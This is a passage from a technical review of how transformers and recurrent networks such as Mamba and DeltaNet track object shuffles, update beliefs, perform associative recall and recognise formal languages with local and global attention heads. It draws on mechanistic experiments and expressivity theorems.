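In one causal intervention, Li and colleagues ran a model on a sequence and on a copy with a different first move. During the run on the copy, they replaced the activations of the first t positions at one layer with those from the original, then measured how far the prediction shifted towards the original answer. If the model updates the arrangement once per layer, the effect of the first move should travel one position further with each layer, whereas under the associative algorithm the distance should double with each layer. They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the arrangement or its parity from the activations at each layer.

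The models fell into two groups, matching the associative and parity-associative algorithms. In both groups, the share of arrangements that a probe could read grew roughly exponentially with depth. In the parity-associative models, a probe could read parity from early layers, well before the full arrangement, while in the associative models it could read parity only at the final layer or not at all. The interventions divided the models in the same way. When the original and the copy ended in arrangements of different parity, replacing part of the prefix in the later layers of a parity-associative model gave an answer with the wrong parity, because the last position already held the parity of the copy and the intervention could change only the rest of the answer.

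As separate evidence, some early-layer heads in parity-associative models attended mainly to odd moves. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd moves than to even ones. The highest scores were 90.1 percent in a three-object model and 83.6 percent in a five-object model, while no head in the corresponding associative models scored above 6 percent. Some of the heads that favored odd moves covered only part of the sequence, such as the moves near the middle or end, so several heads may contribute to one global count.

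In the associative models, the strongest attention links formed a rough tree, with later layers drawing on positions that were spaced farther apart and covered a wider range. The tree had redundant and crossing branches, perhaps because the model computes the answers for many positions at once and the trees for those answers overlap.

Li and colleagues caution that these signatures are "necessary, but not sufficient" for showing that a model runs a given algorithm, because a different calculation could spread information at the same rate. The evidence is strong that the models don't update one move per layer, since a 12-layer model would then get through only about 12 of the 100 moves. The evidence is weaker on how the models compose two spans, especially in the parity-associative case. In that case, the part of the answer that parity doesn't determine took different forms in different training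 runs, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models compute it with brittle rules or memorised cases.

These transformers store partial results at many positions and reuse them, rather than carrying the current arrangement from move to move or starting again from the raw tokens at each layer. This method falls between the GRU's running count and the recomputation in small counting transformers, and it requires a model with enough layers.

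### Generalisation and training

Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to a certain length, usually close to the 100 moves seen in training, and then accuracy fell steeply. Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. In parity-associative models, the predicted parity stayed correct on longer sequences than the full arrangement did, so the composition of spans failed before the parity count. In associative models, parity and arrangement failed at the same length.

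The two types of model differ from early in training. Associative models learn parity and arrangement together, whereas parity-associative models learn parity across the whole sequence before they learn the arrangements. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on progressively longer sequences. All five learned sequences of 25 moves, but only the two that became associative could extend what they had learned to sequences of 50.

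Which algorithm a model learns depends largely on chance. Changing only the order of the training data could change the algorithm. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, while Pythia models tended to learn the associative one if pretrained and the parity-associative one if not. Model size had little effect.

Earlier training could determine which algorithm a model learned. When Li and colleagues first trained models to predict only parity, the models went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, even pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Models trained from scratch always learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained to predict the next token in artificial documents with a few recurring topics. Documents of random tokens had no such effect, so the statistical structure of the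 documents seems to matter. The experiments don't establish why this structure favours the associative algorithm, or whether language models use either algorithm to follow events described in ordinary prose.

### Why a recurrent state is not always enough

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) prove in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that S4 and Mamba, although they are recurrent, are limited to TC⁰ with a fixed number of layers, just like transformers. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, neither S4 nor Mamba can follow five objects through arbitrarily long shuffles, or track a chess game from the start and end squares of each move.

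Writing out the state of such a model after t tokens shows where the difficulty lies:

h(t) = Σ A(t)A(t − 1)···A(j + 1)B(j)x(j), summing over j = 1, …, t

A general matrix can represent a move, and multiplying matrices in a different order usually gives a different result, just as reordering the moves does. But in Mamba, each A(t) is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the state by its own factor, and the product of these matrices is the same in any order. In S4, A is the same at every step, so the product depends only on the number of steps.

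Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal trained networks on three problems with 60 possible answers each, and recorded how many layers each network needed to reach 90 percent accuracy. On the problem that used the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. A plain recurrent network needed only one layer, as did a modified S4 in which the current token sets the whole matrix A, even though its update is still linear. S4 and Mamba had a small advantage over transformers, which needed at least as many layers at each length and often more.

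Later work traced some of these failures to a narrower restriction. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, start with parity. A state consisting of a single number can track it with the rule

h(t) = −h(t − 1) + 1 if the token is 1, and h(t) = h(t − 1) if it is 0

In the parity task, the state starts at 0 and switches between 1 and 0 each time a 1 arrives. This needs a factor of −1, but Mamba's factors lie between 0 and 1. Applying a positive factor repeatedly makes the state settle or grow steadily, never alternate. Grazzi and colleagues prove that a linear recurrent network with finite precision needs at least one negative or complex eigenvalue to solve parity at every length. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales one of its special directions, and a complex one involves a rotation. When they extended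 the range of Mamba's factors to between −1 and 1, its score on sequences longer than those in training rose from chance to perfect.

Counting modulo 3 is harder because the state has to cycle through three values, and multiplying it by a real number can't do that. It provably requires complex eigenvalues, at least in the combined effect of several tokens. This probably helps explain why S4 succeeded at Chang and Bisk's modular counting task and Mamba failed. S4 was designed with complex values, which Mamba dropped.

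Even with negative factors, Mamba still did poorly at following five objects, since its matrices remained diagonal. DeltaNet, another linear recurrent network, has the update matrix

A = I − βkkᵀ

where I leaves the state unchanged, k is a direction of length 1 chosen by the current token, and β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 1, the update erases the part of the state that points along k. If β can go up to 2, the update can reverse that part instead. With k = (1, −1, 0)/√2 and β = 2, A exchanges the first two numbers in the state and leaves the third alone, which is exactly the move L.

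A one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range fully learned to track five objects when each token swapped at most two of them. A five-layer model with the original range generalised only slightly beyond the training length. Arbitrary moves were much harder, because rearranging five objects can take four swaps and DeltaNet makes only one reflection per token. When Grazzi and colleagues spread each move over four tokens, a five-layer model with the wider range tracked the objects through about 50 moves. *DeltaProduct* (2025) builds the same idea into the network by applying several such updates per token.

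By 2026, recurrent models varied widely in their abilities. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) restored complex values to Mamba by letting each token rotate pairs of numbers in the state. Mamba-3 scored 100 percent on parity, while Mamba-2 was at chance. The angle of rotation has to depend on the token. In *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026), a version with fixed rotations scored 4 percent on parity. But two rotations of the same pair of numbers give the same result in either order, so they can't represent a general shuffle, where order matters. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) adds a reflection to each update and reports better tracking of five objects.

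Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, rank these networks by what they can compute. Transformers and Mamba are at the bottom, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 (a successor of RWKV with a richer update) are above them, and recurrent networks with nonlinear updates are at the top. This ranking assumes that the complexity classes involved differ. In one experiment, the models had to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph of one-way links. All the models did well at the sizes seen in training, up to 100 points, but only the nonlinear recurrent network stayed almost perfect up to 300.

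Nonlinear updates make training slower. Theory suggests that hardware can run a linear recurrent network on a long text in a number of rounds close to the logarithm of the text's length, which is 16 to 20 for texts of 64,000 to a million tokens. A nonlinear network probably needs about the square of that number, or 256 to 400. Some nonlinear updates may avoid this slowdown. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) uses one that hardware can still merge in pairs, and solved the five-object task without needing more layers for longer sequences.

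Only some large models use the richer linear updates. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, used a form of DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues in a seven-billion-parameter model that also has attention layers. They note that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 use the same kind of layer without negative eigenvalues. The difference can matter outside abstract puzzles. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, rewrote shuffles as program code that changes variables and occasionally prints them. Linear recurrent networks with the right kind of update did very well, while transformers still failed. But linear networks could do worse than nonlinear ones when the text didn't fully show each change.

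### Updating beliefs in parallel

In a shuffle, every move is visible, but a network often has to infer a changing state from incomplete evidence. The ideal method again works step by step. It starts with the previous probabilities of each state, allows for a possible change of state, and then adjusts for the new token. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) found that trained transformers hold these probabilities in a linearly readable form.

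Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer gets there. They trained it on a process with three hidden states and three tokens, in which each state favours one of the tokens. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x. The attention layer computes approximately

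belief(t) = π + Σ [P(state at t | token at s) − π], summing over s = 1, …, t

where π gives the probabilities before any token arrives. Each token contributes a separate correction, as if it were the only evidence. The correction shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x for every step back, so this head is mostly local, but the distance it covers comes from the process that generated the data.

In a recurrent update, the effect of each token depends on the earlier tokens. The table compares the two calculations for a run of identical tokens, with x = 0.15 and a 60 percent chance that a state emits its favoured token. Each figure is the probability of the state that favours the repeated token.

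| Identical tokens read | Step-by-step update | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| 3 | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| Very many | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The sum becomes overconfident because it counts each repetition at full strength. In the trained transformer, the feed-forward layer then moves the result towards the correct probabilities. The final belief is close to what step-by-step updating would give, though the transformer calculates it differently. The formula for the attention layer matched the trained models well when states emitted their favoured token 20 to 60 percent of the time, and less well outside that range.

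If x is greater than 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so a token's correction changes sign with every step back. Attention weights can't be negative, and transformers with a single head did worse on these processes. In the two-head model, one head learned to handle tokens an even number of steps back. The other learned to handle tokens an odd number of steps back, and its contribution had the opposite sign.

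## Recalling the value paired with a key

Counting reduces many tokens to one number, and tracking a shuffle reduces many moves to one arrangement. In recall, a network has to keep separate facts and later pick out one of them. The usual test is associative recall, which lists pairs of keys and values and then repeats one of the keys:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

The final C is the query, and the correct next token is 3 because 3 followed C earlier. Keys, values and queries in this task are tokens, not the attention vectors with the same names. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used associative recall to compare the internal mechanisms of seven kinds of network.

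### Finding a match by induction

Transformers usually solve associative recall by induction, finding the earlier occurrence of the key and copying what followed it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces the term "induction head" to a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues.

A transformer can do this with two attention heads in successive layers. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends one position back and copies the token there. Each position then holds its own token and the one before it:

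| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own token | A | 2 | C | 3 | F | 9 | D | 1 | C |
| Copied from one position back | – | A | 2 | C | 3 | F | 9 | D | 1 |

In the second layer, an induction head at position 9 compares its token, C, with the copied tokens in the bottom row. Position 4 matches, so the head copies that position's own token, 3. The previous-token head is local, with a reach of one token. The induction head is global because the match can be any distance back. Repeating the two steps for each new token copies a whole string.

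Until the previous-token head has run, the vector at the 3 contains no information about the C before it, so the induction head has nothing to match. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that, to solve the task on a text of N tokens, a single layer has to grow in size roughly in proportion to N. Two layers with one head each need to grow only with the logarithm of N.

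### Restoring a corrupted key

Arora and colleagues trained two-layer networks on about 100,000 sequences, each with 32 pairs and one query, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values. The networks' width, the length of the vector at each position, ranged from 16 to 256. They tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of network.

Three of the seven kinds were attention, Mamba and DeltaNet. A fourth, Based, has a layer of short convolutions (weighted sums over a few neighbouring tokens) followed by a layer of linear attention. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so it can run as a recurrent network with a fixed-size state. The other three were H3, which is an early state-space model, and Hyena and BaseConv, which are built mainly on convolutions.

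At widths of 32 and above, attention gave the correct answer a probability of almost exactly 100 percent. The highest probabilities for the other models were 98.9 percent for Based, 90.3 for Mamba, 85.3 for DeltaNet, 29.9 for Hyena, 8.5 for BaseConv and 1.8 for H3.

To find out how each network reached its answer, Arora and colleagues changed the relevant key in the list. If another letter replaces the C before the 3, the final C has no match, and the probability of 3 falls to a few percent, about what guessing among the listed values would give. They then restored the original activation at one position between the two layers and let the second layer run as usual.

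The position where restoring the vector recovers the answer shows where the information is after the first layer. If the first layer has copied the key to the position of its value, as in induction, restoring the vector at the 3 is enough. If the first layer has already written the answer at the final C, which Arora and colleagues call direct retrieval, restoring the vector there is enough. If the first layer has moved nothing, only restoring the vector at the original C helps, and the second layer carries out the whole retrieval.

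The table gives the probability of the correct answer, in percent, at width 256.

| Network | Intact | Key changed | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

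Attention and Based models store each key at the position of its value, while Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena models have the answer at the query position by the end of the first layer. The only exception among the successful models was a Mamba of width 32, which performed the whole task in its second layer.

The transformers needed position encodings for this task. Without them, accuracy at width 256 fell from 100 to 5.6 percent. A transformer can in principle work out positions from the causal mask, but a head in the first layer doesn't have that information yet, so it can't single out the preceding token. A two-layer model has no spare layer for working out positions first.

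### Mamba's local step

These results suggest that Mamba recalls without pairing neighbours first. But a Mamba layer contains more than its recurrent state. Before each token reaches the state, it passes through a short convolution:

u(t) = w₀x(t) + w₁x(t − 1) + w₂x(t − 2) + w₃x(t − 3)

The model learns separate weights w for each number in the vector and uses the same weights at every position. So the convolution is a local window built into the architecture, and unlike an attention head, it can't adjust its weights to the text.

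Arora and colleagues retrained Mamba with convolution windows of three, two and one tokens, and with no convolution. It learned associative recall only with a window of at least two tokens. Based also failed at the task when they replaced its short convolution with a long one. Access to the previous token seems to provide most of the benefit elsewhere too. In *2Mamba2Furious* (2026), adding a two-token convolution to linear attention improved it considerably, and wider windows added little.

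Arora and colleagues then repeated the restoration test inside the layer, at the output of the convolution. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, the first layer's convolution had moved the key's information to the next key, which in the example is the F after C 3. A four-token window ending at F covers 2, C, 3 and F, so C and 3 can enter the state together there. The remaining model moved the key's information to the key's value, in the second layer.

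Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba does use induction after all, with the convolution associating the key with its value and the recurrent state retrieving the association. This stretches the usual definition, since the key and value are combined at the position of the next key instead of at the value. But it explains why the first test missed the local step, since that test looked only between layers and both steps take place within one layer. It also fits the results for one-layer networks, where Mamba reached 96.3 percent accuracy, slightly more than with two layers, while attention and Based failed.

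Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out the calculation for a simplified Mamba without gates or other nonlinearities. A two-token convolution puts each token next to its predecessor, and the state adds up the products of the two:

M(t) = Σ x(s)x(s − 1)ᵀ, summing over s = 2, …, t

Reading the state with the current token gives

M(t)x(t) = Σ x(s)[x(s − 1)·x(t)]

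The product in brackets is about 1 where the predecessor matches the current token and close to 0 elsewhere, so for the final C, the sum is approximately the vector for 3. An induction head makes the same comparison but against a separate record for each position, whereas this design adds all the pairs together in a single matrix. Koren and colleagues trained a simplified Mamba on recall, and its weights closely matched this design. The network failed completely without the convolution.

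Mamba-3 has no separate short convolution. Lahoti and colleagues replaced it with learned biases and an update that adds the previous token's input to the state alongside the current one. Leaving out the rotations, the update is

h(t) = αh(t − 1) + (1 − λ)Δα·v(t − 1) + λΔ·v(t)

where v is the input to the state, α controls how quickly the state fades, Δ is a step size and λ divides the weight between the two tokens. Chang, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Mamba-3 Integration Rules*, trained versions with 187 million parameters on ordinary text and examined early heads whose memory lasts less than about two tokens. These heads typically placed over 75 percent of their squared weight on the previous token.

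They did so even when Chang and colleagues fixed λ at 1/2 throughout training. Heads that could learn λ drove it close to zero, which removes the current token from the output. Heads with a fixed λ removed it by making the vector that writes a token into the state almost perpendicular to the vector that reads it out. The loss was nearly the same either way. But resetting λ to 1/2 in one early layer of trained models lowered scores by 9 to 20 percentage points on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Removing a part from a trained network can therefore show that the network relies on it, but not whether a network trained without it would find a substitute.

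Attention, a convolution and a recurrent update can thus all supply the previous token. Transformers and the successful recurrent networks differ less in the steps they take than in which part carries out each step and where they store the key-value pairs. Supplying the previous token is not enough for good recall, since Hyena has a short convolution and still did poorly.

### Pairs that are not neighbours

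A fixed window works in associative recall because a value always comes right after its key. In ordinary language, the distance between related words varies. Arora and colleagues give the example of a text in which John had chicken and Mary had pork, followed by the question of who ate the chicken. "John" and "chicken" would be farther apart if the text read "John had some chicken" or "John decided to have chicken."

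A second task, Associative Treecall, tests this. A random grammar generates each string as a tree, in which one symbol of every phrase is the parent of the others. The network is given a symbol as the query and must produce its parent, which may be several tokens away.

The networks mostly used the same mechanisms as before. Attention and Based stored the association at the value, and Mamba wrote the answer directly at the query. Mamba matched or beat the other networks at every width. Surprisingly, it still learned the task when Arora and colleagues trained it without its convolution, scoring 93.4 percent at width 256, compared with 92.2 for Based. In this version, restoring the vector at the value between the layers recovered most of the lost performance. Without a convolution to pair the symbols, Mamba had spread induction over two layers, as a transformer does.

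The pairing step can depend on the structure of the phrase instead of always looking one token back, and in that case a recurrent layer can do it. Treecall is a weaker test of recall than the list of pairs because it used only 20 symbols and its grammar makes some pairings more common than others, so a network can partly memorise the answers. When Arora and colleagues kept a fifth of the possible query–answer combinations out of training, attention scored 95.6 percent on familiar combinations and 68.1 percent on new ones.

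### Learning to recall

Without a convolution, Mamba failed on the simple list either because it can't represent a solution or only because training didn't find one. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, make a strong case for the second explanation. In over 3,000 training runs, transformers learned recall and copying over a wide range of learning rates, while Mamba succeeded only in a narrow range that earlier comparisons could easily have missed. Their recall task includes several queries about each list. The table shows accuracy for one-layer networks.

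| One-layer network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention | 2% |
| Attention with a short convolution | 99% |
| Mamba | 99% |
| Mamba without the convolution | 98% |
| Mamba without gating | 98% |

The attention results fit the two-step account. A single attention layer can make the global match, but it has no earlier layer to pair neighbouring tokens, so a convolution does the pairing instead. Applying the convolution to the attention keys alone, or to the attention values alone, worked as well as applying it everywhere. Making the layer wider did not help.

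The results contradict the claim that Mamba needs its convolution for recall. One well-tuned model that recalls without it is enough to refute that claim, however many other runs fail. Accuracy alone doesn't show how that model pairs neighbours, and Okpekpe and Orvieto found no clear sign of induction heads forming in recurrent networks during training. Their result is therefore compatible with the mechanism in Arora and colleagues' trained models, but it shows that a Mamba layer can solve the task another way.

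Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, varied one factor at a time in small one-layer networks. Each network had a state of 1,024 numbers and had to recall 32 pairs. At a common learning rate, adding a four-token convolution raised accuracy from 51.8 to 98.3 percent in Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet whose state also fades, and from 15.1 to 59.2 percent in Mamba-2.

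Tuning the learning rate brought Gated DeltaNet without a convolution to 87.0 percent, compared with 99.9 percent with one, so training accounted for much of the original gap. Mamba-2 without a convolution never exceeded 17.2 percent. This may be weak evidence about Mamba-2 itself, because Boesch and Wee used their own implementation, which did poorly even with the convolution. The official version reached 95.5 percent after tuning.

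The convolution also reduced the differences in accuracy between recurrent updates. RWKV-7's update can erase what the state holds for one key. Removing that ability lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points without a convolution and by about 3 points with one. A comparison between two recurrent designs can therefore be misleading if only one has a convolution.

The measured effect is smaller on ordinary text. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that removing the convolution from Gated DeltaNet raised the loss on web text only from 3.929 to 3.942 by the end of training. Most words in a text don't depend on recalling a particular pair, so a small change in average loss could hide a larger change in recall. The small change could also mean that other parts of a language model take over the pairing.

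Okpekpe and Orvieto also found that transformers need a second layer, while recurrent networks gain more from greater width. On a string-copying task, a 12-layer Mamba with 80 million parameters scored zero. Doubling its layers, which brought it to 150 million parameters, raised the score to 16 percent, while widening the original 12 layers to reach the same size raised it to 100 percent. A comparison at equal size can therefore favour either architecture, depending on whether the extra parameters add depth or width.

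### The capacity of a fixed state

Some limits remain however well a recurrent network is trained. Suppose a list contains F pairs and each value is one of M tokens. For a given set of keys there are M^F possible lists, and the network needs a different state for each if it is to answer every query correctly. A state of S numbers with b bits each has 2^(Sb) possible settings, so

S·b ≥ F·log₂M

With 32 pairs and 4,096 possible values, each value takes 12 bits, so the state needs at least 32 × 12 = 384 bits. Koren and colleagues prove a version of this bound that allows for some errors. The bound applies to every network that summarises the list in a fixed-size state, whatever its update rule. A transformer avoids the limit by storing a record for every token, so its memory grows with the text.

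*Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves a similar gap for index lookup, the task of returning the symbol at a queried position in a string. A recurrent network needs a state that grows in proportion to the string's length. A one-layer transformer needs a width that grows only with the logarithm of the length, though it has one vector of that width for every token.

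Real networks reach their limits before they run out of bits, because the stored pairs interfere with one another. In the simplified Mamba, the keys are compressed and so not exactly perpendicular, and reading the value for C also picks up a little of the values for A, F and D. Koren and colleagues estimate the chance of correct recall as

P ≈ Φ(√(ND/(F + N)) − √(2 ln V))

where D is the width, N is the number of state entries per channel, V is the size of the vocabulary and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first square root measures the strength of the right answer relative to the interference. The second is roughly how strong the best wrong answer among V tokens will be by chance. For 16 pairs, a vocabulary of 1,024 and N = 16, the formula gives about 19 percent at width 16, 61 percent at width 32 and 97 percent at width 64.

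The best training runs followed this curve closely, and a full Mamba model fitted it after Koren and colleagues adjusted one constant. The memory a network needs, N times D, grows in proportion to the number of pairs but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Adding layers to the simplified model helped as much as enlarging each layer's state by the same factor.

Recurrent networks can fail on a long text even when they have enough capacity. Boesch and Wee gave two-layer networks only four pairs, followed by irrelevant tokens and then the query. Three kinds of recurrent network, all with states large enough for many more pairs, scored about 2 percent, which is chance. They did no better on sequences of 64 tokens than on sequences of 256, so gradual forgetting can't explain the failure. Attention scored 100 percent at every length.

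The cause was the training. Boesch and Wee kept the same architecture but varied the distance between the pairs and the query so that some training examples were easy, and the best runs then reached 100 percent. Seven of ten runs learned the task this way. When every training example used the full distance, one of ten did, even though those runs had several queries per sequence to learn from. These networks read the text in both directions. A forward-only version learned the task in five of ten runs.

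At 512 tokens, training failed in all six runs that lengthened the distance on a fixed schedule and succeeded in all six that lengthened it only while the network's accuracy held up. Boesch and Wee also used this kind of training on recurrent language models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Many of those runs produced models that could recall, but their accuracy fell to chance on tokens not used in this training, so they had not learned a matching rule that works for any token.

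## Recognising strings with local and global heads

Induction combines a step that reads the preceding token with a step that can search the whole text. Other tasks need both kinds of step or only one. Li and Cotterell worked out which tasks a transformer can perform with only local heads, only global heads, or both.

Each task is to recognise a formal language, which is a set of strings, such as all strings that start with the symbol a. The transformer reads a string followed by an end-of-sequence token (EOS) and outputs yes or no at EOS. It has no position encoding. Its strict attention mask lets each position attend to earlier positions but not to itself.

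### Two ways of looking back

Li and Cotterell describe the heads in linear temporal logic, where a statement can be true at some positions in a string and false at others. The statement a is true wherever the token is an a. The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". Two operators refer to earlier positions:

P φ is true at position n if φ is true at some position before n.

Y φ is true at position n if φ is true at position n − 1.

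P means "somewhere earlier", and Y, short for "yesterday", means "at the previous position". A string belongs to the language if the formula is true just after the last token, which is where the transformer reads EOS. For the string abb, that is position 4, where P a is true because position 1 holds an a, and Y a is false because position 3 holds a b.

A global head can do the work of P, and a 1-local head can do the work of Y. A wider local head corresponds to Y≤k φ, which is true if φ is true at one or more of the previous k positions. Li and Cotterell's theorems make these matches exact:

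| Heads in the transformer | Languages it can recognise |
|---|---|
| Global only | Those definable with P |
| k-local only | Those definable with Y≤k |
| Both kinds | Those definable with P and Y≤k together |

*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) gives the result for global heads. For every formula of the right kind, some transformer with enough layers recognises the language it defines, and these are the only languages that transformers of that kind recognise.

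Most real transformers let a position attend to itself, which makes them slightly weaker in this setting. If a string starts with bb, both positions then average over only b's and get identical vectors, so the network can't distinguish the second b from the first. In an experiment on strings that start with bb, the best transformer with a strict mask scored 100 percent, and the best one with the usual mask scored 95.8 percent.

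### The fixed-precision assumption

The theorems assume fixed precision, so every number in the network, including each attention weight, comes from the same finite set of values however long the string is. This means there is a smallest positive weight, and if a head spreads its attention over too many tokens, each weight rounds to zero and the head outputs zero.

This is a problem for P. A global head can test for an earlier a by attending equally to all the earlier a's and checking whether the output is above zero. With too many a's, the output is zero, as if there were none. Li and Cotterell (2025) solve this with a second layer. The table shows their solution for the string ababa, in an extreme case where the weights become zero whenever a head attends to more than one token.

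| Token | a | b | a | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First head finds an earlier a | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mark: an a where the first head found one | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Second head finds an earlier mark | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Either head succeeds | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first head fails at the fourth and fifth tokens, which both have two a's before them, but the second head finds the mark on the third token. Marks stop appearing once the first head is overloaded, so there are never enough to overload the second head.

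The same limit explains why global heads can do no more than P. Only a bounded number of weights can be above zero, so a head can count tokens only up to some threshold. P can also count up to a threshold. For example, P(a ∧ P a) is true when there are at least two earlier a's.

### Five small languages

The table gives a formula for each of five languages. The symbol ⊤ stands for a statement that is true everywhere, so P⊤ means that there is an earlier position, which is false only at the first token.

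| Strings that | Formula | Heads needed |
|---|---|---|
| start with a | P(a ∧ ¬P⊤) | Global |
| end with a | Y a | 1-local |
| contain an a somewhere before a b | P(b ∧ P a) | Global |
| contain ab as neighbours | P(b ∧ Y a) | Both |
| consist of ab repeated | ¬P(b ∧ ¬Y a) ∧ ¬P(a ∧ Y a) ∧ ¬Y a | Both |

A transformer can recognise strings that start with a by using its first layer to mark an a that has nothing before it. A global head at EOS then finds the mark from any distance. Local heads alone can't do this, because each layer extends their reach by only one window. For example, five layers of 1-local heads can use only the last five tokens, so they can't distinguish abbbbb from bbbbbb.

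A 1-local head can recognise strings that end with a, because at EOS it reads the last token. Global heads alone can't, because they can't determine which token came last. Both ab and aba contain an a and a b, so a formula without nested P's cannot separate them. A nested formula can, since P(a ∧ P b) is true for aba and false for ab. But abab and ababa agree on every formula with up to two nested P's, and however many layers a transformer with only global heads has, it can't distinguish long enough alternating strings that end in a from those that end in b.

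How hard it is to recognise a string depends on where the network has to answer. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) evaluates formulas at the last letter instead of after it. Checking whether a string ends with "a" then requires no attention, because the network is already at that letter.

A transformer can recognise strings that contain an a before a b in two layers. The first, a global layer, marks every b that has an a somewhere before it, and the second checks whether any b is marked. Local heads fail because the two letters can be far apart or far from the end of the string.

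**Contains ab as neighbours.** A 1-local head marks every b that comes directly after an a, and a global head then detects whether any b is marked. For example, the b is marked in cabc but not in acb. Induction also uses a local head followed by a global one. This language tests the need for a local head only if the alphabet has a third letter. If the only letters are a and b, any string with an a before a b must switch from a to b at some point, so it contains ab, and global heads are enough.

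The formula for strings that repeat ab has three conditions: every b comes directly after an a, no a comes directly after another a, and the last letter is not an a. A local head can detect a violation of either of the first two conditions at one position, but only a global head can check the whole string for violations.

Li and Cotterell (2025) give a simple test for what global heads can do alone. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one letter at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. Global heads can recognise a language if its smallest automaton never returns to a state it has left. To find an "a" anywhere before a "b", the automaton waits for an "a", then waits for a "b", then finishes. To find "a" immediately followed by "b", it has to go back to waiting for an "a" whenever a "c" follows an "a". To check whether a string ends with "a", it may have to switch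 back and forth between states at every letter.

Some languages are too hard even for a mixture of heads. If a is an opening bracket and b a closing one, a mixture can recognise brackets that are never nested, since those strings are just ab repeated. It can't recognise brackets nested up to two deep, such as aababb. A long run of ab looks the same to local heads whether or not there is an open bracket around it, and global heads can't tell whether the outer bracket has closed since it last opened. (A network that counted brackets could solve this.)

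Another example is {a, b, d}\*a{c, d}\*, which contains strings made of any mixture of a's, b's and d's, then an a, then any mixture of c's and d's. The last letter among the a's and b's must therefore be an a. Any number of d's can come after that a, so it can be out of reach of local heads, and global heads can't determine which letter came last.

### Why a window of one is the most expressive

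Without position encoding, a transformer with a window of one can recognise more languages than a transformer with any wider window. A head with a wider window can detect that the window contains an a, but not where the a is. For example, a 2-local head has one a and one b in its window at the end of both ab and aba. Li and Cotterell prove that adding layers or global heads doesn't solve this problem. For any window wider than one and any number of layers, there are two strings that the transformer can't distinguish, although only one ends with a.

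In the other direction, 1-local heads can replace a wider head. For a window of three,

Y≤3 φ = Y φ ∨ YY φ ∨ YYY φ

The last term looks back three positions, one step at a time, so it needs three layers, while a 3-local head needs one. In general, replacing a k-local head can take up to k layers. With a fixed number of layers, a transformer with a wider window may recognise languages that one with a window of one cannot. Li and Cotterell consider this a minor drawback because modern language models are deep. That is reasonable for a window of four, but for a window of 256 the replacement could take more layers than most language models have.

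A suitable position encoding removes the advantage of a window of one. Suppose the encoding gives each position's remainder after division by 4. At position 10, a 4-local head can attend to positions 6, 7, 8 and 9, which have remainders 2, 3, 0 and 1. Position 10 has remainder 2, so the head can find the previous token by attending only to the position with remainder 1. The same method works for any window no wider than the divisor.

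The usual position encodings don't provide exact remainders. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, analyse rotary encoding and sinusoidal encoding, which adds sine and cosine waves of the position to each token's vector. Both repeat exactly, as remainders do, if their angles are rational multiples of π, but the standard angles are not. ALiBi instead uses a penalty that grows with distance, so at fixed precision every token beyond some distance gets zero weight and the head is effectively local.

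### Tests on strings of up to 500 tokens

To test the theory, Li and Cotterell trained five-layer transformers on strings of up to 40 tokens and tested them on strings of 41 to 500 tokens. Each layer had eight heads, either all local, all global, or four of each. They ran every combination with five random seeds and three learning rates.

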